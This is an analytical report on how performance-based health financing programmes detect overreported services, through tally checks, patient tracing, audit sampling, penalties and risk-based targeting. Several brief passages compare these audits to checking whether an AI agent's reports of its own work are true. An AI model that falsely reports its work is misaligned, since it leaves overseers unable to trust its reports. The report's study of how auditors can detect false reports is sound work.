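| Month | First pentavalent | Second pentavalent | Third pentavalent | Third polio | Pentavalent doses taken from stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 50 | 48 | 45 | 45 | 150 |
| May | 52 | 49 | 47 | 46 | 155 |
| June | 51 | 49 | 88 | 47 | 154 |

June's 88 third doses are an outlier, nearly twice the number in either earlier month. They also exceed the 51 first doses, so the dropout rate, the share of children who start a series without finishing it, is (51 − 88)/51, or −73%. The rate can be slightly negative when children who started in a busy month finish in a quiet one, but no earlier month had close to 88 first doses. Only 47 children got the polio dose due at the same visits as the third dose. The clinic also reports 51 + 49 + 88 = 188 pentavalent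 doses but took only 154 from stock.

The analyst can infer from the office that someone most likely typed 88 instead of 48. With 48, the total is 148 doses, which leaves six for waste, and the polio figure fits.

Consistent fabrication is much harder to find this way. If a nurse adds five invented children to every vaccine column every month, April's figures become 55, 53, 50 and 50. The totals don't change abruptly between months, dropout is a plausible 9%, and the polio and pentavalent figures agree. Only the stock comparison fails, with 158 doses reported and 150 used, and the nurse could hide that by discarding vaccine or altering the stock ledger. The comparison also needs reliable stock records, which Gavi's auditors in Niger did not have. A report that passes these checks may still be false, but they are worth doing because they take little effort and find careless mistakes.

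### How Gavi checks coverage now, and the loss of US surveys

Gavi no longer pays countries per child. In its October funding guidelines, Gavi (2026) gives most of the countries it supports one budget for vaccines and another for cash support, each covering 2026 to 2030. Coverage still matters for judging results, and in July Gavi (2026) proposed to its board that third-dose DTP coverage should rise by two percentage points over the period. It also proposed that coverage should become more even within countries, but set no numerical target because the data were too poor.

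Gavi's 2019 rules also required a nationally representative survey at least every five years. A country could be excused if its coverage was known to be very low, for instance under 50%, and the money would be better spent on vaccinating children. Gavi uses the difference between administrative and survey estimates as its overall measure of data quality, and has described that measure as stable since 2017.

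Many of the surveys came from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) programme, which had run more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984, mostly with US money. That funding ended in February 2025, according to The DHS Program. Abdel Ghany (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in *Written evidence* that the US government had cancelled a contract worth about $237 million that was due to run until 2029. The cancellation affected about 60 planned surveys, including some already in progress for 25 countries.

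The programme continues on a smaller scale. The Gates Foundation gave $39 million, which lasts until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $4 million. By May 2026, six new datasets had come out in six months and 15 surveys were under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), but some countries were still looking for money. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

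Other surveys include UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys and simpler surveys designed only to measure vaccination. Burton, Monasch and colleagues note that national immunization staff frequently conduct the simpler ones themselves, which makes them a less independent check on the staff's own reports. When a country has only one source of national data, WHO and UNICEF base their estimate on that source alone. If a country's surveys stop, its official reports could increasingly become the only evidence of their own accuracy.

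## Tracing patients to confirm that a recorded service took place

A nurse who adds a few invented patients to the register every month can pass a recount, and a national survey includes too few people from any one area to expose her. Patient tracing might expose her because it checks register entries against evidence from outside the clinic's records. Re-running an AI agent's work would similarly check its report against evidence from outside the trace.

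### From a register entry to an interview

The most detailed figures on tracing come from the circumcision programme in Zimbabwe whose records did well in a recount. Population Services International (PSI), a health organisation, ran the programme with the health ministry to reduce the spread of HIV. The Gates Foundation paid PSI for each procedure, and clinic staff earned a fee for each one on top of their base pay. Recruiters called mobilisers signed up the patients. PSI and the mobilisers earned more for patients aged 15 to 29, the programme's target group.

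*Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* (Gorman, Arce and colleagues, 2025) describes how verifiers traced patients. They drew a random one in ten of the records that had passed the recount, then phoned each patient if they could and otherwise looked for him at home. If the patient was a minor, they interviewed a parent or guardian. They asked whether he had been circumcised and, if so, roughly when, in which district, and whether by surgery or with a device called PrePex. The procedure counted as confirmed only if all four answers plausibly matched the record.

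The last three questions guard against copied records. Suppose a clinic circumcises a man in May, and someone later fills in a second form with his name and an October date. He would truthfully say he had been circumcised, so only the date would show that the second form was false. However, a patient who misremembers the date of a real procedure also counts as unconfirmed.

### What the interviews in Zimbabwe found

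The verifiers selected 2,565 patients and failed to interview 1,153 (45%) of them. Of the 1,412 they interviewed, 263 (19%) did not confirm the record. Gorman and colleagues classed these cases as overreporting.

In a recount study of the same programme, which used a larger, overlapping sample, Gorman and colleagues counted 342 such mismatches among 2,010 interviews, or 17%. In 151 of them, the patient said he had not been circumcised. Verifiers said these patients had commonly signed up but not gone through with it. Staff often filled in most of a form in advance, and the verifiers disagreed about whether staff had completed the rest by mistake or on purpose. Another 114 patients got only the date wrong, and 58 only the method. Nearly a quarter of the verifiers thought that some patients did not understand the difference between the two methods.

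Counting only outright denials would lower the mismatch rate from 17% to 7.5%. Even the lower figure does not measure fabrication, because it includes forms that staff completed by mistake and misses copied records.

Gorman and colleagues also examined which patients the verifiers failed to interview and which did not confirm the record. They report odds ratios adjusted for differences between clinics, districts and patients. Odds are the number of cases in which something happened divided by the number in which it did not, and a ratio of 2 means that one group's odds are twice another's.

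| Comparison | Odds ratio for no interview (95% interval) | Odds ratio for an unconfirmed procedure (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15–29 against under 15 | 2.92 (2.38–3.59) | 2.21 (1.49–3.26) |
| Aged 30 or over against under 15 | 2.09 (1.30–3.37) | 1.15 (0.48–2.74) |
| Second verification round against first | 1.14 (0.81–1.61) | 0.39 (0.25–0.61) |
| Interview in person against by phone | – | 1.61 (1.20–2.16) |

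The study's abstract gives 2.92 as the figure for overreporting, but the results give it for patients whom nobody interviewed. The sample's age breakdown implies that verifiers missed about 54% of patients aged 15 to 29 and about 31% of those under 15.

The age group with the higher payment rate was therefore both harder to find and less likely to confirm the record, as one would expect if someone had invented the most profitable patients. But young men may also be away at work, while a boy's parents can answer for him. Men of 30 or over were also harder to find than boys, even though they did not bring in the higher rate, so age itself probably explains some of the missing patients. Age explains the unconfirmed procedures less well, because only the higher-rate group was clearly less likely to confirm them. But men of 30 or over made up just 4% of the sample, and the interval for them is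 too wide to rule out a similar result.

Procedures were much less likely to go unconfirmed in a district's second round of checks. The analysis left out repeat visits to the same site, but staff might have taken part in the first round or heard about it, and then kept better records or invented fewer patients. The drop is harder to interpret because more patients were missing in the second round. When Gorman and colleagues used only patients with complete data, the odds of no interview were 1.88 times as high as in the first. Some false records may therefore have been counted as patients who weren't interviewed instead of as unconfirmed procedures.

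Verifiers found more mismatches in person than by phone. Gorman and colleagues attribute this to better rapport and more chance to probe, and conclude that home visits were worth the extra money. However, verifiers visited the patients they could not reach by phone. A record with a working number may be more likely to describe a real procedure, so the difference does not show that the same patient would have answered differently at home.

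### The patients nobody could interview

A patient who cannot be found might be real and away from home, or might never have existed. The share of all selected records that are unconfirmed therefore depends on an unknown number, *f*, the share of the missing patients who would also have failed to confirm the record:

unconfirmed share = (263 + *f* × 1,153) ÷ 2,565

The share is 10% if every missing patient was real and would have confirmed the procedure (*f* = 0), 19% if the missing patients were like the ones the verifiers interviewed, and 55% if none would have confirmed it (*f* = 1).

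More interviews would not help much unless they reached the missing patients. With 1,412 interviews, the 19% could be off by about two percentage points either way by chance, which is small compared with the 45-point range. Gorman and colleagues adjusted their analysis of mismatches by giving more weight to interviewed patients who resembled the missing ones. This is a reasonable correction for real patients who were out, but it cannot correct for invented ones, because no interviewed patient can represent someone who does not exist.

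Verifiers in the larger sample recorded why they had not interviewed 1,666 of 3,676 patients.

| Reason for no interview | Patients | Share of all selected |
|---|---|---|
| Known locally, but working, moved away or dead | 250 | 7% |
| Unknown locally, too little contact information | 503 | 14% |
| Unknown locally, despite enough contact information | 495 | 13% |
| Unknown locally, invalid address | 143 | 4% |
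| Unknown locally, no further explanation | 160 | 4% |
| Interview data lost | 87 | 2% |
| Other | 28 | 1% |

Thirty-five percent of the patients were not known to anyone in the community. Gorman and colleagues later interviewed 34 of the verifiers, who on average would have expected about 15%. If that guess is right, roughly a fifth of the selected records named someone whom the neighbours should have known but did not. The verifiers made the guess after seeing the results, but they had other reasons for suspicion. Some addresses were bus stops or demolished houses, and some forms had the same signature for several patients. Most verifiers admitted that they had no hard evidence against staff.

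Nearly half of them said that patients had admitted giving false or misleading details to avoid being followed up. Some of these patients were ashamed, and some were schoolboys whose parents had refused consent and who had signed the forms themselves under false names. The programme also did not require an exact address, so a record might name only a large village or a school.

Programmes elsewhere have had similar trouble tracing patients. Antony and colleagues report a partial analysis of Benin's first such survey, in 2013, in which between 12% and 47% of patients could not be found. The World Bank's manual for these programmes puts the figure below 5% when the programme is well designed. In *The unintended consequences of community verifications for performance-based financing in Burkina Faso*, Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali-Gali and colleagues (2017) point out that the source of the 5% figure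 is unclear, and they also found that a low percentage of missing patients can be a bad sign.

### When the tracers invent the interviews

In 2016, the researchers studied patient tracing around seven health facilities in Burkina Faso through 92 interviews and 241 observation sessions. The programme's verifiers copied patients' details from the registers onto two forms. They kept the form with the medical information and gave the other to interviewers from a local association, who tried to find the patients. The verifiers could then compare what each patient had told the interviewer with what the facility had recorded.

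The association's interviewers received up to $4.19 for each patient, before the association took its share. They earned nothing if a patient was temporarily away, or if the patient's answers disagreed with the clinic's record. The programme chose this rule to stop interviewers from inventing answers, but the rule gave them a reason to produce answers that matched the record.

Two interviewers posed as officials of the programme to get into the registers and copy the medical details they needed. One of them reported finding all 24 of his patients in a single day, although the expected number under the guidelines was about seven. The village health workers who had supposedly helped him said he had never contacted them. After an unsuccessful day, another interviewer filled in two forms by himself while a researcher watched. The association's final report gave a success rate of nearly 100%.

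Supervision did little to stop this. One verifier, who was friendly with the interviewers, told them when and where he would visit the next day. Clinic staff also stood to gain if their patients were "found", and some helped interviewers search the registers.

Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues observed interviewers from only one association in Burkina Faso, so their study cannot show how common such fraud was across the country. Zitti, Coulibaly and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative study of community verification processes*, found that interviewers in Mali had also falsified forms, more often in towns than in the countryside.

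Other ways of paying interviewers have their own problems. Benin's programme paid organisations a fixed sum regardless of how many patients they traced. The interviewers those organisations hired earned too little to cover their costs, so they had little reason to search hard. In Zimbabwe, the verifiers earned a daily rate, which gave them no direct reason to invent interviews, but some worked for PSI, which earned money for each procedure. Four verifiers said that a mobiliser had deliberately led them to the wrong patient.

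### Memory, privacy and fear

An interview can give the wrong result even when the patient answers honestly. People are likely to remember a circumcision, although the verifiers in Zimbabwe sometimes asked about it up to a year later. A routine consultation is easier to forget. In Burkina Faso, some elderly patients could not remember which illness had taken them to the clinic. Other patients had visited more than four times in three months for different illnesses, so the interviewer could not tell which visit the form recorded. Some women denied having had a postnatal check-up because they thought of it as part of the delivery.

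Finding the right person was hard. In one batch of 32 patients, only three had a mobile phone number on record. Many villagers used nicknames that did not appear in the register, and the association's coordinator said that more than 20 people in a village could share a name.

Tracing can also harm patients. The interviewers in Burkina Faso were supposed to speak to patients alone, but held most interviews in front of relatives, neighbours or village health workers. All the interviewers in 2016 were men, and some husbands objected to a stranger contacting their wives. One woman said her husband had assumed the caller was her lover. Other patients feared that clinic staff would learn what they had said and retaliate, which gave them a reason to confirm whatever was in the register.

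To protect confidentiality, the programme did not trace patients who had come for family planning, HIV or tuberculosis. That was probably right, but it meant staff could invent records of those services without any risk that an interviewer would ask about them.

### Why a recount cannot replace tracing

A programme that relies on recounts to avoid these problems may miss invented patients. Gorman (2024), in *Increasing the Use of Verification Results within Performance-Based Financing Programs*, concludes from the Zimbabwean data that recounts are a poor proxy for tracing. One reason is the near-zero correlation between sites' scores on the two checks.

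The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison covered 136 sites, averaging at most about 15 interviews each. If 17% of all patients at a site would fail to confirm their records, an estimate from 15 interviews would typically be off by about ten percentage points. Errors that large would hide a modest relationship between the two scores.

Watching staff prepare for a recount gives better evidence. Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali Gali and Ridde (2020), in *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing*, report on the six clinics in Burkina Faso where observers saw staff recording services they had not performed. Two days before one audit, three health workers spent four hours at a colleague's home counting consultations. When the count of young children was low, one of the workers suggested adding children who had not come. At the same clinic,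 a birth attendant completed the monitoring chart for a delivery that had taken place while she was at a wedding in another city.

Staff counted the false consultations together with the real ones, so when the auditor's count of the same register differed from theirs, the cause was usually an addition error. Auditors looked for signs of falsification, such as a whole page written in the same pen, and staff changed their methods to avoid leaving them. Six clinics are too few to establish how common this was, but they illustrate why a matching recount is weak evidence that patients received care.

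### Why payment often ignores the results

Even programmes that trace patients often pay according to the recount of records. In Gorman's review of ten published verifications, three did not include tracing and another three traced patients but did not use the results to hold anyone to account, so payment in six of the ten was based on records alone.

Cost is one reason, but another is that officials cannot agree on what the results mean. In Burkina Faso, a patient might be missing because the entry was false, the name was misspelt or the interviewer had not looked. Managers there wanted a threshold above which they could call the results fraud, but never settled on one. When Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues collected their data, the programme had not penalised any clinic or shown staff the results. Benin's programme hardly analysed its tracing data and did not use them to punish anyone.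 It later suspended tracing while officials designed a better procedure.

Zimbabwe's programme reduced staff's future payments when a recount or an interview failed to support their reports, and dismissed staff it concluded had committed fraud. Gorman and colleagues recommend that programmes cut payment when a patient's answers contradict the record. They advise against cutting payment when a patient cannot be found, unless the programme can estimate how many patients go missing for reasons outside the clinic's control.

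This protects clinics whose patients move around, but it also rewards inventing patients outright. A nurse risks losing money for copying a real patient's details onto a second form, but not for making up a person in a large village. Gorman and colleagues also suggest collecting fuller contact details, which would make an invented person easier to spot. They advise programmes not to pay per case for services that carry a stigma, because patients may not want to be found.

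## How many reports to audit, which ones, and at what cost

No programme can afford to interview every patient in a register, so auditors check some entries and rely on the risk of a check to deter clinics from falsifying the rest. How well this works depends on how many entries auditors check, how often a check exposes a false claim, and what the clinic then loses.

### When a false claim does not pay

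Suppose a nurse can report a delivery that never happened, for which the programme pays *b* dollars. Auditors check a share *a* of all claims, and a check exposes a false claim with probability *d*. Exposure costs the clinic *F* dollars in total, including repayment. On average, the false claim loses money if

*a* × *d* × *F* > *b*

If a clinic is paid $5 for a delivery, and auditors check 10% of claims and expose 60% of the false ones they check, the penalty *F* must exceed 5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60), or about $83. That is nearly 17 times the claim, because 94 of every 100 false claims go undetected. If the clinic only had to repay the $5 when caught, each false claim would still earn it $4.70 on average.

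| Share of claims audited | Penalty needed if a check exposes 60% of false claims | Penalty needed if it exposes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $833 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $83 | $500 |
| 100% | $8.33 | $50 |

A recount exposes hardly any invented patients whose records are complete, so no realistic penalty would make recounts a deterrent to inventing them.

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a government can save money by checking rarely and fining heavily, because catching offenders is expensive and fining them is cheap. But clinics have too little money to pay heavy fines. Grover and colleagues put the average quarterly bonus in the Zambian pilot at about $1,900. If a programme could take no more than that from a clinic, auditing 10% of clinics with a 60% chance of detection would deter only false claims worth up to 0.06 × $1,900, or $114 a quarter.

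Later economists asked which reports to check when only the reporter knows the truth and checking costs money. In Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), a lender checks the borrowers who say they cannot pay, because they are the ones who would gain by lying. For clinics, the equivalent claim is an unusually high count. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that random audits can keep reports truthful more cheaply than audits that are certain to happen, and that rewarding people whom an audit finds truthful can help.

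These models describe a reporter who knows the odds of an audit, compares the gain from lying with the expected loss, and decides whether to lie. Clinic staff may not know the odds, and the nurse who invents a patient may not be the one who pays the fine. A fine also cannot deter an honest mistake, although it might persuade a clinic to keep better records. Whether a penalty would affect an AI model's behaviour is a separate question.

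Large penalties also hurt honest clinics when audits wrongly reject true claims. Suppose 10% of true claims fail an audit, perhaps because patients have forgotten the visit. With 10% of claims audited and a penalty of $83, an honest clinic would lose an average of 0.10 × 0.10 × $83, or 83 cents, per $5 claim. That is a sixth of its income from the service, so officials have good reason to hesitate before fining a clinic based on an interview.

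### How many reports to check

An auditor who only wants to know whether a programme has any false reports needs only a fairly small sample. If a share *q* of reports is false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen reports include no false ones is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If 5% are false, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one false report, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

That assumes the auditor recognises every false report. If the check catches only 80% of them, then 4% of reports are both false and detectable. The auditor now needs 0.96ⁿ to fall below 0.05, which takes 74 reports. Dividing 3 by *q* × *d* gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 75. Rarer problems need much larger samples. If only 1% of reports are false, the auditor needs 299 even with a perfect check.

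These numbers are for a large pool of reports. With 140 clinics, of which seven overreport, 48 visits are enough, but that is about a third of the clinics. The reports also have to be independent of one another. An auditor learns little about the other clinics from 59 reports that all come from three clinics, or about an AI agent's reports on web research from 59 final reports on its coding tasks.

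Estimating how common false reports are takes more work. If three of the 59 reports are false, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. To get within two percentage points, the auditor would need about 456 reports. The auditor also has to correct the estimate for false reports that the check misses. If a check that catches 80% of false reports finds that 4% of reports are false, the true rate is 5%, but the auditor can make that correction only if somebody has measured what share of false reports the check catches.

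For deterrence, the share of reports audited matters more than the number. Auditing 59 of 590 reports gives each one a 10% chance of being checked, while auditing 59 of 59,000 gives each a 0.1% chance. The auditor is about equally likely to find a false report in either case, but the penalty needed to deter a $5 false claim rises from $83 to $8,333.

An audit programme may find few false claims because it deters them or because its checks miss them, so a low hit rate is hard to interpret without an independent test of the checks.

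### Predicting which clinics overreport

When most clinics report accurately, most random audit visits go to clinics with nothing to correct. In risk-based sampling, auditors more often visit the clinics they consider more likely to overreport. Grover and colleagues tried to identify those clinics from data.

A survey team recounted nine services for every month of 2013 at 140 Zambian clinics, 105 in the pilot districts and 35 elsewhere. A clinic counted as overreporting in a quarter if its reported figures would have earned it a bonus at least 10% higher than the recounted figures would. Between 15% and 23% of clinics overreported in any one quarter. Over the year, 58% never overreported, and six clinics did in all four quarters.

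The researchers compared random sampling with four classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases: naïve Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest. They trained each on the first quarter and applied it to the other three. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the most accurate. The last row of the table below shows a rule that labels every clinic honest; its accuracy follows from the share of clinics that overreported.

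| Method | Measure | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Hit rate | 19% | 15% | 23% | 20% |
| Revisiting the previous quarter's overreporters | Hit rate | – | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Random forest | Accuracy | 87% | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| Labelling every clinic honest | Accuracy | 81% | 85% | 77% | 80% |

Grover and colleagues compare the random forest's 87% with random sampling's 19%, but the first figure is accuracy and the second is a hit rate. The hit rate is the share of visited clinics that had overreported, which for a random sample will be close to the share of all clinics that overreport. Accuracy is the share of all clinics that the classifier labels correctly, including the many honest ones. A rule that labels every clinic honest is useless to an auditor, yet its accuracy came within eight percentage points of the random forest's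 in three of the four quarters and was higher in the other.

The random forest's hit rate in the first quarter must be between 58% and 100%. Twenty-six clinics overreported, and an accuracy of 87% means the classifier made about 19 mistakes. If all 19 were honest clinics that it flagged, auditors would visit 45 clinics and find 26 overreporters. If all 19 were overreporters that it missed, auditors would visit seven clinics, and all seven would have overreported.

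The study also reports a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85 for the random forest, but these are probably averages over honest and overreporting clinics, so they don't establish the hit rate. Normally, precision would be the hit rate and recall the share of overreporters found. With 26 overreporters among 140 clinics, that reading would imply an accuracy of about 95%, not 87%.

### What the $1,311 saving consists of

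The study's estimate of savings comes from a simple cost function:

total cost = *n* × (cost of one more visit − *p* × fine) + fixed cost

Here *n* is the number of clinics visited and *p* is the share of them that overreported. For a single clinic, Grover and colleagues used $1,600 for the average cost of verification, $800 for one more visit, and a fine equal to the whole $1,900 bonus. With random sampling, *p* was 0.19, so the cost was $1,600 + $800 − 0.19 × $1,900, or $2,039. With the random forest, *p* was 0.88 and the cost fell to $728.

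The whole difference of $1,311 comes from additional fines. Each audit visit costs the same, and a fine only moves money from the clinic back to the programme. The formula also needs a hit rate, but 0.88 is an accuracy. The lowest hit rate consistent with the first quarter's accuracy is 58%, which would make the cost $1,298. The average of $1,600 presumably already includes the $800 for a visit. If so, both totals are too high, but the difference between them is unaffected.

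The cost of finding each overreporter is a better measure of targeting's value. At $800 a visit, it is about $4,200 if 19% of visits find an overreporter and about $1,400 if 58% do. The saving would be real if auditors could get such predictions before the visit.

The study does not show that auditors could use its classifiers to predict which clinics had overreported before a recount. The classifiers' inputs included both the reported and the recounted figures for all nine services. An auditor has the recounted figures only after a recount, and could then find the clinics that had overreported without a classifier, by multiplying both sets of figures by the programme's prices. In their working paper, Grover and colleagues advise programmes to apply the trained classifier to the clinics' reported data, but they did not test a classifier that had only those data. A programme might use the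 figures from its routine district checks instead, but nobody has tested that in Zambia either.

The stronger finding is that overreporting persists. Of the clinics that overreported in the first quarter, 58% did so again in the second, when 15% of all clinics overreported. An auditor can use this pattern without machine learning by rechecking the clinics that failed the last check.

The hit rates in the table are still optimistic, because the researchers knew every clinic's result from the previous quarter. An auditor who visited 28 random clinics in the first quarter would have found only about five of the 26 overreporters. Revisiting those five and choosing 23 others at random would produce about six hits in the second quarter. A random sample of 28 would produce four, and the published comparison had 12. The advantage over random sampling would grow as the auditor accumulated records.

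Even a good classifier would share the weaknesses of the check whose results it was trained on. The Zambian team compared reports with tally sheets and registers, so a clinic that invented patients but got its sums right counted as honest. Training on such data would steer auditors towards clinics with messy paperwork. To find fabrication, a programme would need to train on the results of patient tracing, which are uncertain when patients can't be found.

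### Why some audits must stay random

If auditors visit only the clinics that a model flags, every other clinic can overreport without risk. A clinic that has passed several checks might realise this. Because *a* is zero for the unflagged clinics, the deterrence inequality can't hold for them, however large the penalty.

Random audits also let a programme notice when its predictions have gone out of date. Clinics may change how they misreport once they learn what leads to an audit. Grover and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model only on data from the first quarter, before any clinic could react to being flagged. A working programme would keep adding new audit results, and if these came only from flagged clinics, the model would never be trained on new kinds of overreporting elsewhere. The researchers suggest periodically retraining it on a fresh random sample.

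A programme can combine targeted and random audits and still estimate the overall rate of false reports. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 reports, then audits a random half of those and a random 5% of the other 900. The auditors find 20 false reports among the 50 flagged ones and one among the 45 unflagged ones. That is 21 out of 95, or 22%, but the sample contains a larger share of the flagged reports than of the others. Each false flagged report represents two, and the false unflagged report represents 20, so the estimate is 60 false reports in 1,000, or 6%.

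Much of that estimate comes from a single false report. If the auditors had found no false reports among the 45, the estimate would have fallen to 4%, so the random sample shouldn't be too small if the overall rate matters. The split of audits between the two groups also determines the penalty needed to deter false claims. If an audit has a 60% chance of detecting a false claim, deterring a $5 one takes a penalty of about $17 in the flagged group and $167 in the other.

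Côte d'Ivoire's counter-verification mixes the methods in a similar way. Auditors choose regions, then districts, then primary care facilities, using perceived risk, the number of earlier visits and random selection (Kiendrébéogo et al.). They always include referral hospitals. They pick the services to recount at random, so a facility cannot prepare only the registers it expects them to open.

After their experience in Benin, Antony and colleagues also favoured risk-based checks. They would concentrate on services with high volumes, high prices or complicated rules, and on clinics with unusual figures, while keeping some random selection. McIsaac, Kutzin and colleagues (2018) suggested in a World Health Organization editorial, *Results-based financing in health*, that Zambia could cut its verification costs substantially by adopting risk-based methods, as Zimbabwe had done.

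### What programmes spend on verification

Published costs vary enormously, partly because they cover different activities.

| Programme | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Burundi, 2011 | Counter-verification | 1% of overall spending |
| Burundi, national programme | All verification | 16% of programme costs |
| Benin, 2013–14 | All verification | $0.50 per $1 of bonuses |
| Argentina | Outside verification contracts | About 10% of the maximum bonuses |
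| Zambia, 2012–14 | One external audit | 1.5% of the pilot's $15 million |

The first Burundian figure comes from Grover and colleagues, and the second from Antony and colleagues. The smaller figure excludes the time of district and clinic staff. Verification had taken 25–30% of the budget in Burundi's pilot, when non-governmental organisations managed the scheme.

Grover and colleagues give a lower figure for Benin, about 30 cents per dollar of bonuses, probably because they counted only the cost of tracing patients. Antony and colleagues report that Benin's programme spent $958,484 on verification and $1,936,075 on bonuses between July 2013 and June 2014. Community organisations received 61% of the verification money, or 30 cents per dollar of bonuses, to trace patients, but the programme hardly analysed the results.

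Benin's ratio overstates what a normal programme would spend, because verifiers also checked clinics in the trial's comparison group, which earned no performance bonus. But the ratio excludes staff time. The programme's technical assistants in the districts spent 67% of their working hours on verification, and told the researchers that this left too little time for coaching clinics. Slow verification also contributed to delays of up to eight months between a service and its payment, which weakens the bonus as an incentive.

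A separate Belgian-supported scheme in Benin spent far less. According to *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin*, it spent €106,714 on verification by peer review in 2016 and €28,965 on counter-verification by associations of health service users. The scheme covered five districts with almost 1.8 million people, so verification and counter-verification together cost about eight euro cents per person, compared with about 40 US cents per person in the larger programme's eight districts. However, the cheaper scheme counted technical assistance separately, and its lower cost is no evidence that its peer reviewers caught as much.

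Argentina's Plan Nacer pays provinces instead of clinics. Grover and colleagues derive their estimate from verification contracts worth 6.7% of the programme's basic per-person payments. Those payments make up 60% of the most a province can receive, and performance bonuses make up the other 40%, so the contracts cost about 4% of the maximum total, or 10% of the maximum bonuses.

In Zambia, the external audit took place once, although it was meant to be repeated every two quarters. The 1.5% also leaves out the continuous internal checks, which must have cost more. McIsaac and colleagues note that only 47% of the budget for the clinics in the scheme went to incentive payments, and that administration, including verification, took a large part of the rest. They expected verification to become cheaper as the programme matured.

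### What clinics lose when a check fails

Burundi's penalties rise with the size of the discrepancy. Grover and colleagues report that a discrepancy above 5% in either direction should lead to a fine, and that one of 10–20% costs the facility 10% of its bonus. Each quarter, auditors visit one randomly chosen district in each of four provinces, rotating to reach every province within a year. They check the district hospital and a random quarter of the health centres.

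In a province with three districts, a health centre's chance of an audit is therefore 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8% a year. Suppose a centre there earns $1,000 a quarter honestly and adds $150 in false claims, gaining $600 over a year. Even if an audit always exposed the false claims, the expected fine would be about $10 (a 1/12 chance of losing 10% of a $1,150 bonus). Deterrence would have to come almost entirely from the routine recounts. According to a study that Antony and colleagues cite, Burundian officials rarely imposed sanctions, and then only in part.

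The Mozambique programme studied in *The effect of a performance-based financing program on HIV and maternal/child health* is much stricter. Verifiers check every indicator at every facility each quarter, first against the registers and then against patient files and pharmacy records. A facility loses its whole payment for any indicator with a 10% discrepancy. If a third or more of its indicators have such discrepancies, it loses all its performance payments for the quarter. Salary supplements from the programme make up 20–50% of an average health worker's pay, so staff would notice the loss.

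Under that rule, a clinic that has earned $100 for one service and claims $115 risks losing the entire amount. The false claim loses money on average if the chance of detection is above 13%. The rule does not punish a clinic that inflates its figures by 9%. It may also make an honest clinic that loses a register forfeit everything it earned for that service.

Benin rarely imposed its penalties, and Zambia's $1,900 fine was an assumption in the cost calculation, not an average of fines clinics had paid.

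Without fines, audits rarely recover enough money to cover their cost. If each overreporting clinic in Zambia had claimed $500 too much, a random visit with a 19% chance of finding overreporting would recover $95 on average and cost $800. Kiendrébéogo and colleagues similarly concluded that the savings from catching fraud and overreporting in Côte d'Ivoire may not justify the expense of counter-verification. They still defend it because it deters overreporting and builds trust in the data. The overreporting it deters does not appear in any programme's accounts, and researchers can estimate it only by comparing clinics that face different audit rates.

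## Field experiments on pay, audits and false reports

Zambia's performance-based financing pilot included an experiment on whether the threat of an audit deters overreporting. The trial's registry entry, *Impact evaluation of Zambia Health Results-Based Financing Pilot* (ISRCTN, 2014), lists the effect of audit likelihood on reporting accuracy among the main research questions.

### Audit odds of 10, 30 and 100% in Zambia

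The researchers randomly assigned the pilot's clinics a 10%, 30% or 100% chance of being audited, and told each clinic its chance. The expected penalty for a false claim was therefore ten times as high in the 100% group as in the 10% group. If staff weigh the chance of an audit as the deterrence inequality assumes, overreporting should have been rarest in the 100% group.

Grover and colleagues used each clinic's group as an input to their classifiers, but they give overreporting rates only for all clinics combined, so their paper does not show whether the clinics that expected an audit reported more accurately.

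With 105 pilot clinics, or about 35 in each group if the groups were equal, the sample could have revealed only a very large effect in any one quarter. When about 19% of clinics overreport, the rates in two groups of 35 can easily differ by 18 percentage points by chance. Audits that were certain to happen would have had to eliminate almost all overreporting for their effect to be distinguishable from chance. Combining the four quarters would help, but less than having four times as many clinics, because the same clinics tend to overreport repeatedly.

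Auditors eventually visited every pilot clinic, including those that had expected a 10% chance of a visit. Those clinics would have good reason to doubt such odds if the ministry announced them again.

### An audit threat in Ghana

A trial in Ghana measured how expecting an audit affected rule-breaking by clinic staff, but it did not measure false reports. In *Governance and the Effectiveness of Public Health Subsidies*, Dizon-Ross, Dupas and Robinson (2015) describe a programme they set up in 72 rural clinics to give free bed nets to pregnant women. In January 2012, staff at a random half of the clinics learned that audits would begin within a month. If the audits found that staff had charged for nets or given them to ineligible people, the programme would close and the community would lose its supply.

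The researchers also tested extra pay. Staff handed out the nets themselves in 48 of the clinics, and those at a randomly chosen half of these clinics received a fixed bonus of about $60 a month, a quarter of the median health worker's salary.

To measure misconduct, the researchers sent men to ask for a net, although men were obviously ineligible. They scheduled five of these visits to each clinic before the audit announcements and five after. Other interviewers visited women listed in the antenatal registers and asked whether they had received a net and what they had paid.

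Neither the audit threat nor the bonus had a meaningful effect. There was little misconduct to prevent. The undercover visitors in Ghana got a free net on about 2% of attempts, and staff asked for a bribe on about 5%. IPA's *Governance and the Effectiveness of Public Health Subsidies*, a summary from the organisation that ran the fieldwork, suggests that staff were already highly motivated. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what audits would do in clinics where staff often break the rules.

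Giving out vouchers instead of nets did affect performance, for the worse. At the other 24 clinics, staff gave women a voucher to exchange for a net at a local shop. The researchers expected this to reduce bribery, since people would pay less for a voucher than for a net. Instead, the share of women who got a net at their first visit fell by 17.8 percentage points, from 74.4%. Some staff said they felt distrusted, which may explain the drop. It may also be because fewer people near these clinics had heard of the programme.

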